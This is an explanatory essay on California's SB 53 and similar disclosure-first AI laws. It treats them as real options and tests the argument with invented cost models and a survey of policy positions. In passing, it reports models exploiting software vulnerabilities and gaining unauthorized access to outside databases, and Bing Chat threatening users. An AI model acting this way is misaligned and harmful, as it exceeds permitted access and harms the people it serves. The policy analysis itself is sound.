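# Disclosure and Incident-Reporting Mandates as a First Step Before Substantive AI Rules

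## What are disclosure-first AI laws, and why compare them to options?

Disclosure-first AI laws require the companies that build the most powerful AI models to publish how they manage severe risks and to report serious incidents to the government. They set few requirements for how safe a model must be. California enacted the first such statute in the United States, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), on 29 September 2025. It applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose systems whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and part of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI take a similar approach.

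One defence of these laws compares them to options. It holds that a legislature that does not yet know which safety rules would work should first gather information through disclosure, which imposes a small burden that it can later lift, and decide about the rules afterward. The comparison makes this defence easier to check, because an option is worth its price only under certain conditions, which a disclosure law may or may not meet.

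### Why legislators know so little

Developers know far more about their models than legislators do, because they train the models, hold the internal test results and see how the models behave before release. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by an expert group that advised the state's governor, found "systemic opacity" in the industry, including gaps in information about where training data comes from, what safety and security practices companies follow, how they test models before release, and what happens afterwards. In the findings that open SB 53, legislators similarly said that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public (*California SB 53 September 2025*, in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation, 2025).

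The technology also changes faster than statutes do. California took thirteen months to get from passing its first frontier AI bill to enacting a replacement. Between a draft in March 2025 and the final version in June, the governor's experts concluded that the evidence linking AI models to weapons risks and loss of human control had grown, according to a passage quoted in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. By November 2026, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study, described once-hypothetical risks as documented, including models finding and exploiting unknown software vulnerabilities and gaining unauthorized access to outside databases.

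David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the classic account of this predicament in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can easily change its course, but they cannot foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are clear, people have invested in the technology and formed habits around it, so changing its course is slow and expensive.

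Ziosi and colleagues describe a related problem, which they call an evidence dilemma. Rules that come too early may entrench policies that do not work, and rules that come too late leave society exposed. Collingridge worried that control gets harder with time, whereas the evidence dilemma is mostly about the harm that may happen while a legislature waits. A disclosure law is meant to ease both problems by speeding up learning.

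### How California arrived at disclosure

California first tried to regulate the safety of models directly. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote Senate Bill 1047, and both houses passed it in August 2024. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, build the means to shut it down promptly, and write a safety protocol and publish a redacted copy. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. The bill would have prohibited release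 if the risk of such harm was unreasonable.

Under the bill, independent auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved regulations updating the bill's definitions. The attorney general could have held developers liable for harm from models under their direct control, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The penalty for a violation that led to injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30 percent for a repeat violation.

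Much of the technology industry fought the bill, and some researchers also disliked it. Engadget named the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li among the critics in *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller specialized ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He also objected that the bill was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", but he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. Only the complaint about evidence resembles the option argument, because it is a reason to gather information first, whereas the other objections are reasons to write a different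 bill.

That same month Newsom asked Li, Carnegie Endowment president Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, the dean of computing at the University of California, Berkeley, to supply the missing analysis. Their group published a draft in March 2025, took public comments, and released the final report on 17 June. According to the Governor of California's press release, *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (2025), their brief was to help the state develop workable guardrails from a scientific analysis of the models' capabilities and risks. In the report, Bommasani and colleagues proposed that the state require more transparency from developers, protect whistleblowers and collect reports of adverse events. They summed up this approach as "trust but verify" and did not endorse any particular bill.

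Wiener already had a smaller bill before the Legislature, SB 53, which covered a public computing cluster and protection for whistleblowers at AI companies. On 9 July 2025, three weeks after the report came out, he announced amendments that turned it into a transparency law for the largest developers. The new duties put into law what several companies had already promised to do voluntarily. Newsom signed SB 53 a year to the day after he had vetoed its predecessor. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) includes a statement in which Li, Cuéllar and Chayes wrote that the act moved the state towards the principles in their report.

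California's law can be read as an attempt to learn what the state didn't know, or as a weaker version of Wiener's first bill. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, his second bill left out the shutdown capability, the duties before training and the annual audits. It also extended the deadline for reporting incidents from 72 hours to 15 days and replaced penalties tied to computing cost with a cap of $1 million per violation. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that lawmakers weakened the law after the technology industry lobbied them.

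When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he criticized it for defining dangerous models by their size, yet he signed SB 53, which keeps the same threshold of 10^26 operations and reserves its heaviest duties for companies with large revenues. He could defend both decisions, since a poorly targeted duty to publish wastes less than a poorly targeted prohibition. Still, political bargaining explains the record at least as well as scientific caution does. The option argument may be a good reason to have SB 53 even if it isn't why California passed it.

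### Disclosure mandates and substantive rules

A disclosure mandate is a legal duty to publish information or report it to an authority, with no required level of safety. A substantive rule is a legal duty to meet a standard, pass a test or refrain from an activity. Suppose a large developer finds in testing that its new model gives expert help in making a nerve agent, and that the safeguards often fail to stop it. SB 1047 would have forbidden the company to release the model if the resulting risk was unreasonable. SB 53 requires the company to publish a summary of its risk assessment and the results by the day of release, but does not itself forbid the release.

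The contrast is less clean than the two examples suggest, because SB 53 also requires large developers to comply with their own published frameworks. If the company in the example had promised in its framework never to release such a model, the release would break the law, and the attorney general could seek a penalty. So California enforces a safety standard of a sort, but each company writes its own and can change it if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

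SB 1047 contained many disclosure requirements. In *Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought its main effect would have been to make developers write, publish and follow safety protocols of their own choosing, which is close to what SB 53 does. His summary omits the bill's prohibition on unreasonable risk, which would have let a court judge a release against a standard the company had not written. Still, his summary shows that the two terms fit individual clauses better than whole statutes.

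Taken as a whole, though, SB 53 is mostly a disclosure law. Wiener calls SB 1047 a liability law and SB 53 a transparency law, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*. The state's nonpartisan fiscal adviser, the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), likewise described the existing requirements as largely a matter of public reporting in its January 2026 review of a proposed state AI safety commission with power to regulate companies.

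### The comparison with an option

Suppose a woman wants to buy an old house but has doubts about its foundations. She pays $2,000, which covers an engineer's inspection and persuades the seller to hold the house for her at the agreed price for thirty days. If the foundations are sound, she buys the house. If they need $100,000 of work, she walks away and has lost $2,000. She has bought what economists call a real option, which is the ability, without the obligation, to take a costly step later, once more is known. "Real" distinguishes it from the financial options that traders buy on shares. The $2,000 is well spent only because the engineer's report might change her mind.

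In a disclosure law, the price of the option is what developers spend on writing frameworks and reports, plus what the state spends on receiving and reading them. This buys information about the models, their risks and the companies' precautions. Exercising the option means adopting substantive rules. If the reports are reassuring, legislators can leave the law as it is or repeal it, having spared the industry unnecessary rules. This approach is attractive because it imposes the full cost of strict regulation only where the evidence supports it, and a formal model can quantify that advantage.

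California's recent proposals show what exercising the option might look like. On 18 November 2026, Newsom's office published recommendations for mandatory safety standards. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would write baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing throughout training and deployment, and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown. It could also cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI without human input. The recommendations would also shorten the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. These are proposals, and legislators could not introduce bills before 7 December, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The bill that Newsom vetoed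 in 2024 already included independent checks, a means of shutdown and a reporting deadline of a few days. Someone who favours the option view will say the state waited until it had grounds to act, while a critic will say it lost two years.

The analogy is loose in places. The house buyer pays for the inspection, reads the result and makes the decision herself. Under SB 53, the companies bear much of the cost, a state agency receives the incident reports, and the Legislature decides. The house also stays the same during the buyer's thirty-day option, while developers keep training and releasing models. Her option expires on a known date, but SB 53 sets no deadline for legislators to choose, and the annual review it requires from the Department of Technology covers only the law's definitions of the models and companies it applies to.

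Nor did the Legislature describe SB 53 as an option. Its findings speak of alerting policymakers to serious risks, and they mention further legislation only for the case where models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, become dangerous. The fuller account, on which SB 53 generates evidence for future policy, comes from Ziosi and colleagues. They are well placed to explain the idea but hardly neutral about it: Scott Singer was a lead writer of both their study and the 2025 report, and Cuéllar worked on both as well. The option is therefore an interpretation of these laws, and it has to earn its place by the evidence. It rests on four claims, which the following sections test:

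1. The mandate is cheap. Its cost must be small beside the cost of the substantive rules that it postpones, and small beside the value of what legislators learn.
2. Legislators can undo it. They must be able to repeal or replace the law without lasting damage, and this is not obvious, since Bommasani and colleagues themselves warn that early choices about governance can shape policy for a long time afterwards.
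3. It yields information that bears on the decision. Reports that would read the same whether the models were safe or dangerous cannot help anyone choose between strict rules and none.
4. Legislators will act on that information. If they would pass the same laws whatever the reports contained, or pass none, then the public has paid for an option that nobody was going to use.

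## When is it worth paying for information before setting rules?

In the 1970s, economists studying decisions about wild land worked out a general version of the house buyer's reasoning. The same method helps calculate when a legislature should pay for information about AI before writing rules.

### What waiting is worth

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers a government that must decide whether to allow development on a tract of land now, later or never, when the development can't be undone. The government knows what it would gain from developing today, but not how much the untouched land will be worth in future. For instance, a plant that grows there might turn out to have a medical use.

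Analysts used to handle such uncertainty by replacing each unknown future benefit with its average and choosing whichever plan had the higher total. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, admitted that he had done this himself. The method overlooks the fact that a government that leaves the land alone can learn more and then choose again. Let D be the later benefit of developing the land and P the later benefit of preserving it, and let E stand for an average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The gain from being able to learn before choosing is then

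Quasi-option value = E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P])

The first term is the average result for a government that finds out the true values and then picks the better plan. The second is the result for a government that picks one plan in advance. The difference is never negative, because choosing separately for each outcome cannot do worse than making one choice for all of them. It is zero when the same plan is best whatever the government learns, because information that cannot change the government's decision has no value to it.

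The French economist Claude Henry reached a similar result in the same year. His *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974) considers a ring road around Paris that would have cut through public forests. Henry proved that planners who work with averages make irreversible choices too often, even if they are not risk-averse. Linnemer (2026), in *Man of Merit*, recounts that Henry spent the 1970s writing both theory and detailed case studies of environmental decisions.

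The value of waiting for information can be large. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, estimated it for a mountainous part of Mexico where a wild relative of corn grows back each year without replanting. Using partly hypothetical figures, they assumed a one-in-four chance that preserving the area would pay off, which put the expected future benefit of preservation at less than $0.8 billion, compared with $3.1 billion for development. Even so, the chance to find out whether preservation would pay off was worth about $330 million. Immediate development made sense only if its first-period benefits exceeded those of preservation by more than $330 million.

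A government may still be right to act without waiting. Arrow and Fisher wrote that an irreversible action may be the right one, because irreversibility only lowers its benefits, which the planner then weighs against the costs. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) quoted this passage in *Quasi-Option Value*, replying to the economist A. Myrick Freeman, who had concluded that quasi-option value could be negative. They argued that he had confused it with the net benefit of preservation. The chance to learn never lowers the value of waiting, but waiting can still be worth less than going ahead.

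In *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994), Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to companies. A company can build a factory today, at a cost it cannot recover, or wait to see whether the price of its product rises or falls. Dixit and Pindyck compared this opportunity to a call option, which gives an investor the right to buy a share at a fixed price. Fisher noted that the right to postpone and the information gained by waiting are each valuable only because the company also has the other.

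Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, showed how the two kinds of option value differ, although Fisher had thought they were formally the same. In one of Traeger's examples, a project costs 1 and later pays either 4 or nothing, with equal probability. If the planner goes ahead today, the average gain is 2 − 1 = 1. If the planner waits one period and learns which payoff is coming, the gain is 3 half the time and zero otherwise. If the delay reduces any gain by a tenth, waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 3 = 1.35 with learning and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 without it.

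The quasi-option value, 0.45, is the difference between these last two figures. It is what learning adds for a planner who has already decided to wait. Dixit and Pindyck's option value is how much more waiting is worth than the better of acting now and never acting, here 1.35 − 1 = 0.35. If the delay shrank gains by 40 percent, waiting would be worth only 0.9, so the planner should act now, even though learning would still add 0.3 to the value of waiting.

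In *Information and the concept of option value* (1989), Michael Hanemann distinguished Arrow and Fisher's option value from the value of information in the decision as a whole. Option value is the value of information on the condition that the planner has kept the choice open. Fisher and Hanemann explained that it is never smaller than the value of information in the whole decision and can be larger. Someone who defends a disclosure law by pointing to everything the state would learn is using the potentially larger figure. It is fairer to compare the law with the best thing the legislature could have done without it, which may have been to adopt rules immediately.

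The simplest proofs also assume an all-or-nothing choice, whereas a legislature can regulate a little or a lot. When the amount can vary, economists have found cases where the prospect of learning seems to justify a larger irreversible commitment. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argued that the prospect of learning favours caution more widely than such cases suggest. Some earlier papers had treated sufficient conditions for the cautious result as necessary, but the result can still hold without them. One apparent exception, a company deciding how much capital to buy, disappears under a less restrictive definition of the effect. They accepted two other exceptions as real but judged them somewhat special and probably unimportant in practice.

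For AI, it is harder to say which choice is irreversible. Companies cannot recover what they spend complying with a rule, and nobody can undo the harm from a model released too early. Sunstein's *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) points out that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs only one way. Irreversibility alone therefore cannot settle whether legislators should regulate or wait. Rinehart's *The Value of Waiting* (2025) uses option reasoning to support delay, while Gibson and Tang use it to support cautious regulation that governments keep revising.

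### Waiting for information and paying for it

Delay has value only if the decision-maker learns something during it. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that advises governments on policy, lists the opportunity to learn as a third condition for quasi-option value, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. In Arrow and Fisher's model, the information arrives with time, whatever the government does with the land.

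Fisher and Hanemann conceded in 1985 that this was unrealistic, since someone usually has to pay to find things out. They thought the argument still held as long as the government could pay for the research separately from the development. For example, botanists can study a plant's medicinal properties without anyone clearing its habitat. The study must also cost less than the information is expected to be worth.

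Even without a disclosure mandate, legislators learn about AI from academic research, news reports, accidents and whatever companies choose to publish, including what the main developers were already publishing before SB 53. The benefit of a mandate is only what legislators learn beyond this, which may be much less than everything in the reports.

Sometimes the only way to learn is to take the step being considered. To find out whether a structure off the California coast holds enough oil to sell, an oil company has to drill a well. Miller and Lad (1984), in *Flexibility, learning, and irreversibility in environmental decisions*, pointed out that Arrow and Fisher's conclusion does not apply to such cases, and Freeman made the same point independently. If only development brings the information, the prospect of learning is a reason for some development.

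In *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, the French economist Christophe Charlier showed that the extra reason for caution can disappear when new information comes only from making an irreversible commitment. His example was the release of genetically modified organisms.

The best size for a first step depends on how quickly it yields information. Freeman assumed that even the smallest development reveals everything, which would justify a very small trial. Fisher and Hanemann replied that the returns might diminish more gradually, so a larger trial could be best. They also doubted that the oil well example was typical, since the main uncertainty about wild land is usually the value of what would be lost, which research can address without any building.

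Both kinds of learning matter for AI. Some dangers may show up only after a company releases a model and millions of people try to misuse it. This favours releasing some models, perhaps to a limited group first, which is a less cautious conclusion than Arrow and Fisher's. But governments also learn some things only by regulating, such as what an independent safety test costs and whether it catches dangerous models. That is a reason to try some substantive rules early, since a disclosure mandate can collect reports of what went wrong after a release but can't show how well an untried rule would have worked.

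### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented, and the units could be billions of dollars. Suppose advanced AI will turn out to be either severe or mild. The severe case has probability p = 0.2 and causes harm of L = 100 unless the legislature steps in. The mild case causes no harm. Substantive rules cost K = 30 and prevent all harm that has not yet happened.

The legislature could instead pass a disclosure mandate, which costs d = 2 and later reveals which of the two cases is true. In the severe case, h = 10 of the 100 in harm happens while legislators wait for the answer. The legislature wants the lowest expected cost, and it has three choices:

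- Adopting rules now costs 30, whichever case is true.
- Never regulating costs 0.2 × 100 = 20 on average.
- Passing the mandate first, and adopting rules only if AI proves severe, costs 2 + 0.2 × (10 + 30) = 10 on average.

The mandate halves the expected cost compared with the next best choice. If the probability of severe harm is 0.4, the expected cost is 30 for rules now, 40 for no rules and 18 for the mandate, so the mandate still wins. The saving peaks at 16 when the probability is 0.3. Rules now and no rules then each cost 30, so a legislature without further information has no reason to prefer one over the other.

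Real reports will not be this reliable, and real legislators may not act on them. Suppose that the reports give a warning with probability s if AI is severe, and a false alarm with probability f if it is mild. When there is a warning, legislators adopt rules with probability e. When there is none, they do nothing. The expected cost of the mandate is then

d + p[h + seK + (1 − se)(L − h)] + (1 − p)feK

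The bracketed term is the cost in the severe case. Society suffers the early harm h for certain. With probability se, the reports give a warning and legislators act on it, which costs K. Otherwise, the reports miss the danger or legislators ignore the warning, and the rest of the harm follows. The last term is the cost of adopting rules after a false alarm.

Suppose the reports catch half of severe cases (s = 0.5) and raise a false alarm in a tenth of mild ones (f = 0.1), and legislators always act on a warning (e = 1). If AI is severe, the average cost is 10 + 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 90 = 70, which contributes 0.2 × 70 = 14. False alarms contribute 0.8 × 0.1 × 30 = 2.4. Adding the mandate's price of 2 brings the total to 18.4, which removes most of the mandate's advantage over never regulating.

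| Choice | Expected cost if p = 0.2 | Expected cost if p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules now | 30 | 30 |
| Never regulate | 20 | 40 |
| Mandate first, perfect reports | 10 | 18 |
| Mandate first, s = 0.5, f = 0.1, e = 1 | 18.4 | 31.8 |

With perfect reports, the mandate is the cheapest choice when the probability of severe harm is between about 0.03 and 0.70. With imperfect reports, which miss half of the severe cases, that range shrinks to between about 0.15 and 0.37, so at a probability of 0.4 the mandate costs more than adopting rules straight away. The case for disclosure first is therefore strongest for people who are unsure whether AI is dangerous. Imperfect reports are of little use to someone who is already fairly confident either way.

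### How good the information has to be

The formula is easier to read when p = 0.2 and the other costs are filled in. The expected cost of the mandate becomes

20 + 2 − e(12s − 24f)

Never regulating costs 20, and the mandate costs 2. If AI is severe, rules save 60 (100 − 10 − 30), which gives 12 when multiplied by the 0.2 probability that it is severe. Unnecessary rules cost 30, which gives 24 when multiplied by the 0.8 probability that AI is mild. The mandate beats never regulating only if e(12s − 24f) is greater than 2.

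| What varies | What stays fixed | The mandate beats never regulating if |
|---|---|---|
| Detection, s | f = 0.1, e = 1 | s is above about 0.37 |
| Willingness to act, e | s = 0.5, f = 0.1 | e is above about 0.56 |
| Harm while waiting, h | perfect reports, e = 1 | h is below 60 |
| Harm while waiting, h | s = 0.5, f = 0.1, e = 1 | h is below 26 |
| Price, d | perfect reports, e = 1 | d is below 12 |
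| Price, d | s = 0.5, f = 0.1, e = 1 | d is below 3.6 |

A low price is not enough to make the mandate worthwhile. If the reports gave a warning equally often for mild and severe AI, say half the time, and legislators followed them, the expected cost would be 28, much worse than never regulating. Making the mandate free would only reduce this to 26, because the legislature would still be adopting rules more or less at random. Since mild AI is four times as likely as severe AI, those rules would usually be unnecessary.

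Even a free mandate is useful to legislators only if it produces warnings more than twice as often when AI is severe as when it is mild. The reports in the example pass this test because they give warnings five times as often when AI is severe. A warning raises the probability that AI is severe from one in five to five in nine. The expected remaining harm is then 50, more than the 30 that rules cost, so it makes sense to act.

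Legislators' willingness to act matters as much as the quality of the reports. If they act on a warning only half the time, the mandate costs 20.2, slightly more than never regulating, even if the reports are equally good. If they never act, the public pays 2 for the mandate and gets no benefit. Better reports and more responsive legislators each make the other more valuable. With perfect reports, the mandate would pay for itself if legislators acted on just one warning in six.

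With perfect reports, the mandate can be worthwhile even if the share of total harm that happens during the wait, h, is more than half. With the imperfect reports, the limit falls to about a quarter. Delay may also make the rules themselves more expensive, as Collingridge feared. Their cost could rise from 30 to 80 with perfect reports before the mandate became worse than never regulating, but only to about 39 with the imperfect ones.

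Several small weaknesses can together make the mandate a bad choice even if none would alone. Suppose that reports still catch half of severe cases and give false alarms in a tenth of mild ones, but legislators act on three warnings out of four, and 20 units of the harm occur during the wait. The expected cost is then about 20.05, slightly more than the cost of never regulating.

A mandate is harder to justify when compared with a legislature that waits without paying for information. Suppose that academic research and voluntary publication alone would catch 40 percent of severe cases, with the same rate of false alarms as a mandate, and that legislators always act on a warning. Waiting would then cost 17.6 on average, compared with 18.4 for a mandate that catches 50 percent. In this example, a mandate would have to raise detection from 40 percent to about 57 percent to justify its price.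 Estimating the real increase for AI would require comparing what the reports reveal with what outsiders already knew.

The answer also depends on the size of the harm. If both L and h are ten times as large, never regulating costs 200 on average, and rules now still cost 30. A mandate with perfect reports costs 28, only slightly less than immediate rules. With the imperfect reports it costs 117.4, because they miss half of the severe cases and each miss is now much more harmful. People who think AI could cause a catastrophe therefore have good reason to reject a disclosure-first law even if they accept the whole option argument, as long as they also believe the rules would work.

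### What the example leaves out

That last condition may not hold. The example assumes that rules always prevent the harm that has not yet happened, but real rules may fail or do damage of their own, for example by pushing development to places with weaker oversight or protecting large companies from smaller rivals. If rules prevented only half of the remaining harm, they would be worth much less, and so would the information that led legislators to adopt them. In that case, with the same imperfect reports, p = 0.2, and the original values of L and h, the mandate would cost 22.9, and the legislature would do better never to regulate.

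However, the example leaves out any benefit from changes in how developers behave. A company that must publish its risk assessment may test its models more carefully because outsiders will read the result. If this reduced the expected harm of 20 by a tenth, the mandate would cover its cost even if no legislator read the reports. That would be a sound reason to pass the law, but it is separate from the options argument, and evidence for it would not show that disclosure helps legislators choose better rules.

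The decision model also assumes only two possible states of the world and one moment of learning. A reassuring report about this year's AI models is weak evidence about next year's, so a legislature may have to pay for information repeatedly, and the harm during the wait may grow as the models improve. The probability of severe harm is also unknown. Analysts can calculate the range of probabilities for which each choice is best, as above, but people will still disagree about which range applies.

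The formula's largest simplification is to assume that a single decision-maker pays for the information, reads it and acts on it. Under the AI laws, those jobs fall to developers, officials and legislators, who want different things. A developer that expects a candid report to lead to expensive rules has a reason to write a vague one, so reports may become less informative as legislators become more willing to act on them. The formula treats detection and willingness to act as independent, so it would overstate the value of a law under which greater willingness to act reduces detection.

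## Who argues for disclosure first, and who draws other conclusions from the same uncertainty?

Most writers on frontier AI policy agree that nobody yet knows how dangerous the models will become, but they disagree about what a legislature should do in the meantime. Much of the disagreement is about whether good evidence will appear if no law requires anyone to produce it.

### Will evidence arrive without a mandate?

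Rinehart, writing in February 2025 for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank in Washington, expects legislators to learn by waiting. People often complain that technology changes faster than law, which is known as the "pacing problem". Rinehart argues that a widening gap between the two is often a reason to hold back. He thinks a new rule has to be worth the flexibility that regulators give up by adopting it.

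He gives two more reasons why waiting may do little harm. Existing law already covers much of what AI companies do, through consumer protection, product recalls, court cases and more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other governance documents. Rushed state laws could also leave the public worse off than no new laws. On existential risks, he thinks "detection is more important than prevention".

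That remark about detection fits poorly with passing no law. To detect a dangerous model before its release, someone outside the company has to learn what the company's tests found, whereas product recalls and consumer protection cases usually begin after a product has reached the public. Rinehart's reasoning also applies mostly to substantive rules, since a legislature that has only required reports can still adopt any rules later. To extend the argument to disclosure, he would have to show that reports are expensive, hard to abolish or uninformative.

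Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argued in the same month that legislators who wait for evidence will get a skewed sample of it. Companies publish selectively. For example, after Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat sent threatening messages to some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers tend to study harms that are easy to measure, and many of them have worked for, or taken money from, the companies that regulation would affect. A clean record is also weak evidence that a rare disaster won't happen. The space shuttle Challenger launched successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986.

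Lawyers make the problem worse by commonly advising companies not to put dangers in writing, because an opponent in a lawsuit can obtain the document and show it to a jury. Without a legal duty, companies therefore have a reason to leave some risks unrecorded. If Casper and colleagues are right, a mandate not only opens existing files to outsiders but also makes companies create records that would not otherwise exist. But companies will still fear lawsuits when the law requires a report, and that fear will affect how candidly they write it.

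Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules from process regulation, which covers any limit on how developers work and is therefore broader than disclosure. In the food industry, a required nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, though not always a decisive one. But they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, because governments improve their understanding through those rules.

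On this point they disagree with Newsom's veto message and with a 2024 article, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, in which seventeen authors called for strong evidence of risk before any "highly committal policy". Casper and colleagues complained that the article's milestones were too vague for anyone to tell when researchers had met them. They also objected that it left out the company ties of five authors, including Fei-Fei Li. The article now carries a general notice that some authors have unlisted affiliations.

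Their own list has 15 objectives, and it goes well beyond SB 53:

- Governments would set up institutes to study AI, and developers would register frontier models with them.
- Developers would document each model's intended uses, risks, security, computing power and shutdown procedures, and would monitor it after release.
- Independent assessors would examine the risks as well.
- Courts could compare a developer's documents with those of its competitors.
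- The remaining objectives include whistleblower protection, incident reporting and labels on AI-generated content.

By their count in February 2025, the European Union fully met nine of the objectives and partly met five, while the United States met only one, by having a federal AI safety institute.

They answer the objection that all this would burden developers by saying that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already publicly committed to the most demanding items, such as risk assessments and staged releases. Those commitments make the mandate less burdensome but also less useful, because a company that already does these things and publishes the results has less left to reveal.

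Another objection is that disclosure would lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is the purpose of evidence-based policy. Their answer is the option argument, though they don't call it that, and it assumes that persuaded policymakers act.

### Trust but verify

Five of the seventeen people who wrote the 2024 article, including Li, later worked on California's report. In that report, Bommasani and colleagues define evidence broadly, counting historical comparisons, simulations and attempts to make models misbehave as well as observed harm. They point out that people could predict a nuclear weapon would cause extensive harm without watching one explode.

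Following an international scientific review of AI safety, the report separates risks with established evidence, such as scams, bias and privacy violations, from risks with growing but incomplete evidence, such as AI-assisted hacking, biological attacks and loss of human control. Some experts thought the second group was decades away, while others expected society-wide harm within months. The report advises policymakers to concentrate on marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what people could already do with older tools such as search engines.

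Much of the newer evidence came from the developers. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that its models were close to meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. A month later, Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Both companies published this before SB 53 existed. Rinehart could cite these disclosures as proof that the public learns a good deal without a mandate. Casper and colleagues could reply that the public learned only what two companies chose to publish.

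Bommasani and colleagues use historical cases to argue that governments should check what companies publish. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, yet they paid for campaigns that cast doubt on the evidence. Researchers at ExxonMobil modelled global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections speculative. Bommasani and colleagues do not accuse AI companies of similar motives. They conclude that governments should use the industry's expertise but have independent parties verify its claims, since a company can distort public understanding even when evidence is available.

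The tobacco case is weaker support for disclosure than it looks. Independent researchers had strong evidence linking smoking to lung cancer in the 1950s, and the US Surgeon General confirmed the link in 1964. Two years later the government required a single line on cigarette packs saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Companies had lobbied against stronger warnings, and weak federal rules overrode tougher state efforts. Legislators didn't know everything the companies knew, but they knew enough to do much more than they did.

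Another case in the report supports making rules earlier. In 1988 a graduate student released a program that spread by itself and compromised 5 to 10 percent of all computers on the internet within a day. Researchers had known about the underlying weaknesses for years, but policymakers responded to individual incidents without changing the design. By the time the internet became a commercial network, its insecure foundations were too entrenched to replace. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the chance to set good policy does not last indefinitely, which is a reason to gather information quickly and not spend too long on it.

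### Who will be able to use the information?

*Radical Optionality* (2026), an essay from the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), a legal research organisation, rests on four assumptions. The first is that AI capable of changing society at least as much as the industrial revolution did may arrive within ten years. The second is that nobody knows what this AI will be able to do or how best to govern it. The third is that its military uses mean it will inevitably need some government oversight. The fourth is that governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they cannot wait until the technology arrives to start.

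In their essay, Winter and Bullock (2026) conclude that governments should regulate little for now but prepare to regulate well. They differ from Rinehart in their assumption about capacity. In their view, a right to regulate later is of little use to a government that has no staff who understand the models and no secure way to receive companies' secrets. They therefore want governments to spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on keeping their choices open. They believe that even a 5 percent chance of a measure helping would justify the expense many times over.

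They also reject strict rules in advance, because governments predict technology badly. Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992 to deal with home taping, and the personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost immediately. Their argument depends on this premise, because the arithmetic about a 5 percent chance would by itself justify strict safety rules as readily as reporting duties. Strict rules fail their test only because they think these rules hold back innovation and reporting duties barely do.

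They would combine publication, which lets academics and civil society check companies' claims, with confidential reports to government, which can contain more sensitive detail. Independent audits, whistleblower protection and better pay for government experts would come next. As an example of a light burden, they cite a federal reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed. They estimate that it would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

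Winter and Bullock call state transparency laws a second-best option. They argue that confidential reporting belongs with the federal government because states generally lack the capacity to process detailed reports securely and use them. Under California's SB 53, however, a state office receives the incident reports, so a reader could accept their whole argument and still doubt that the law does much to keep later policy options open. Winter and Bullock nevertheless opposed the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate removed from a 2025 budget bill by 99 votes to 1, because Congress passes so few laws that it might have put nothing in place of the state laws.

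They take seriously the objection that officials with new powers will look for reasons to use them, and they answer that elected representatives should supervise the agencies. Their claim that regulatory regimes are harder to change than people expect is a bigger problem for their position. They use it against early strict rules, but it would also apply to reporting duties, unless something about those duties makes them easier to abolish.

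### Learning from a limited release

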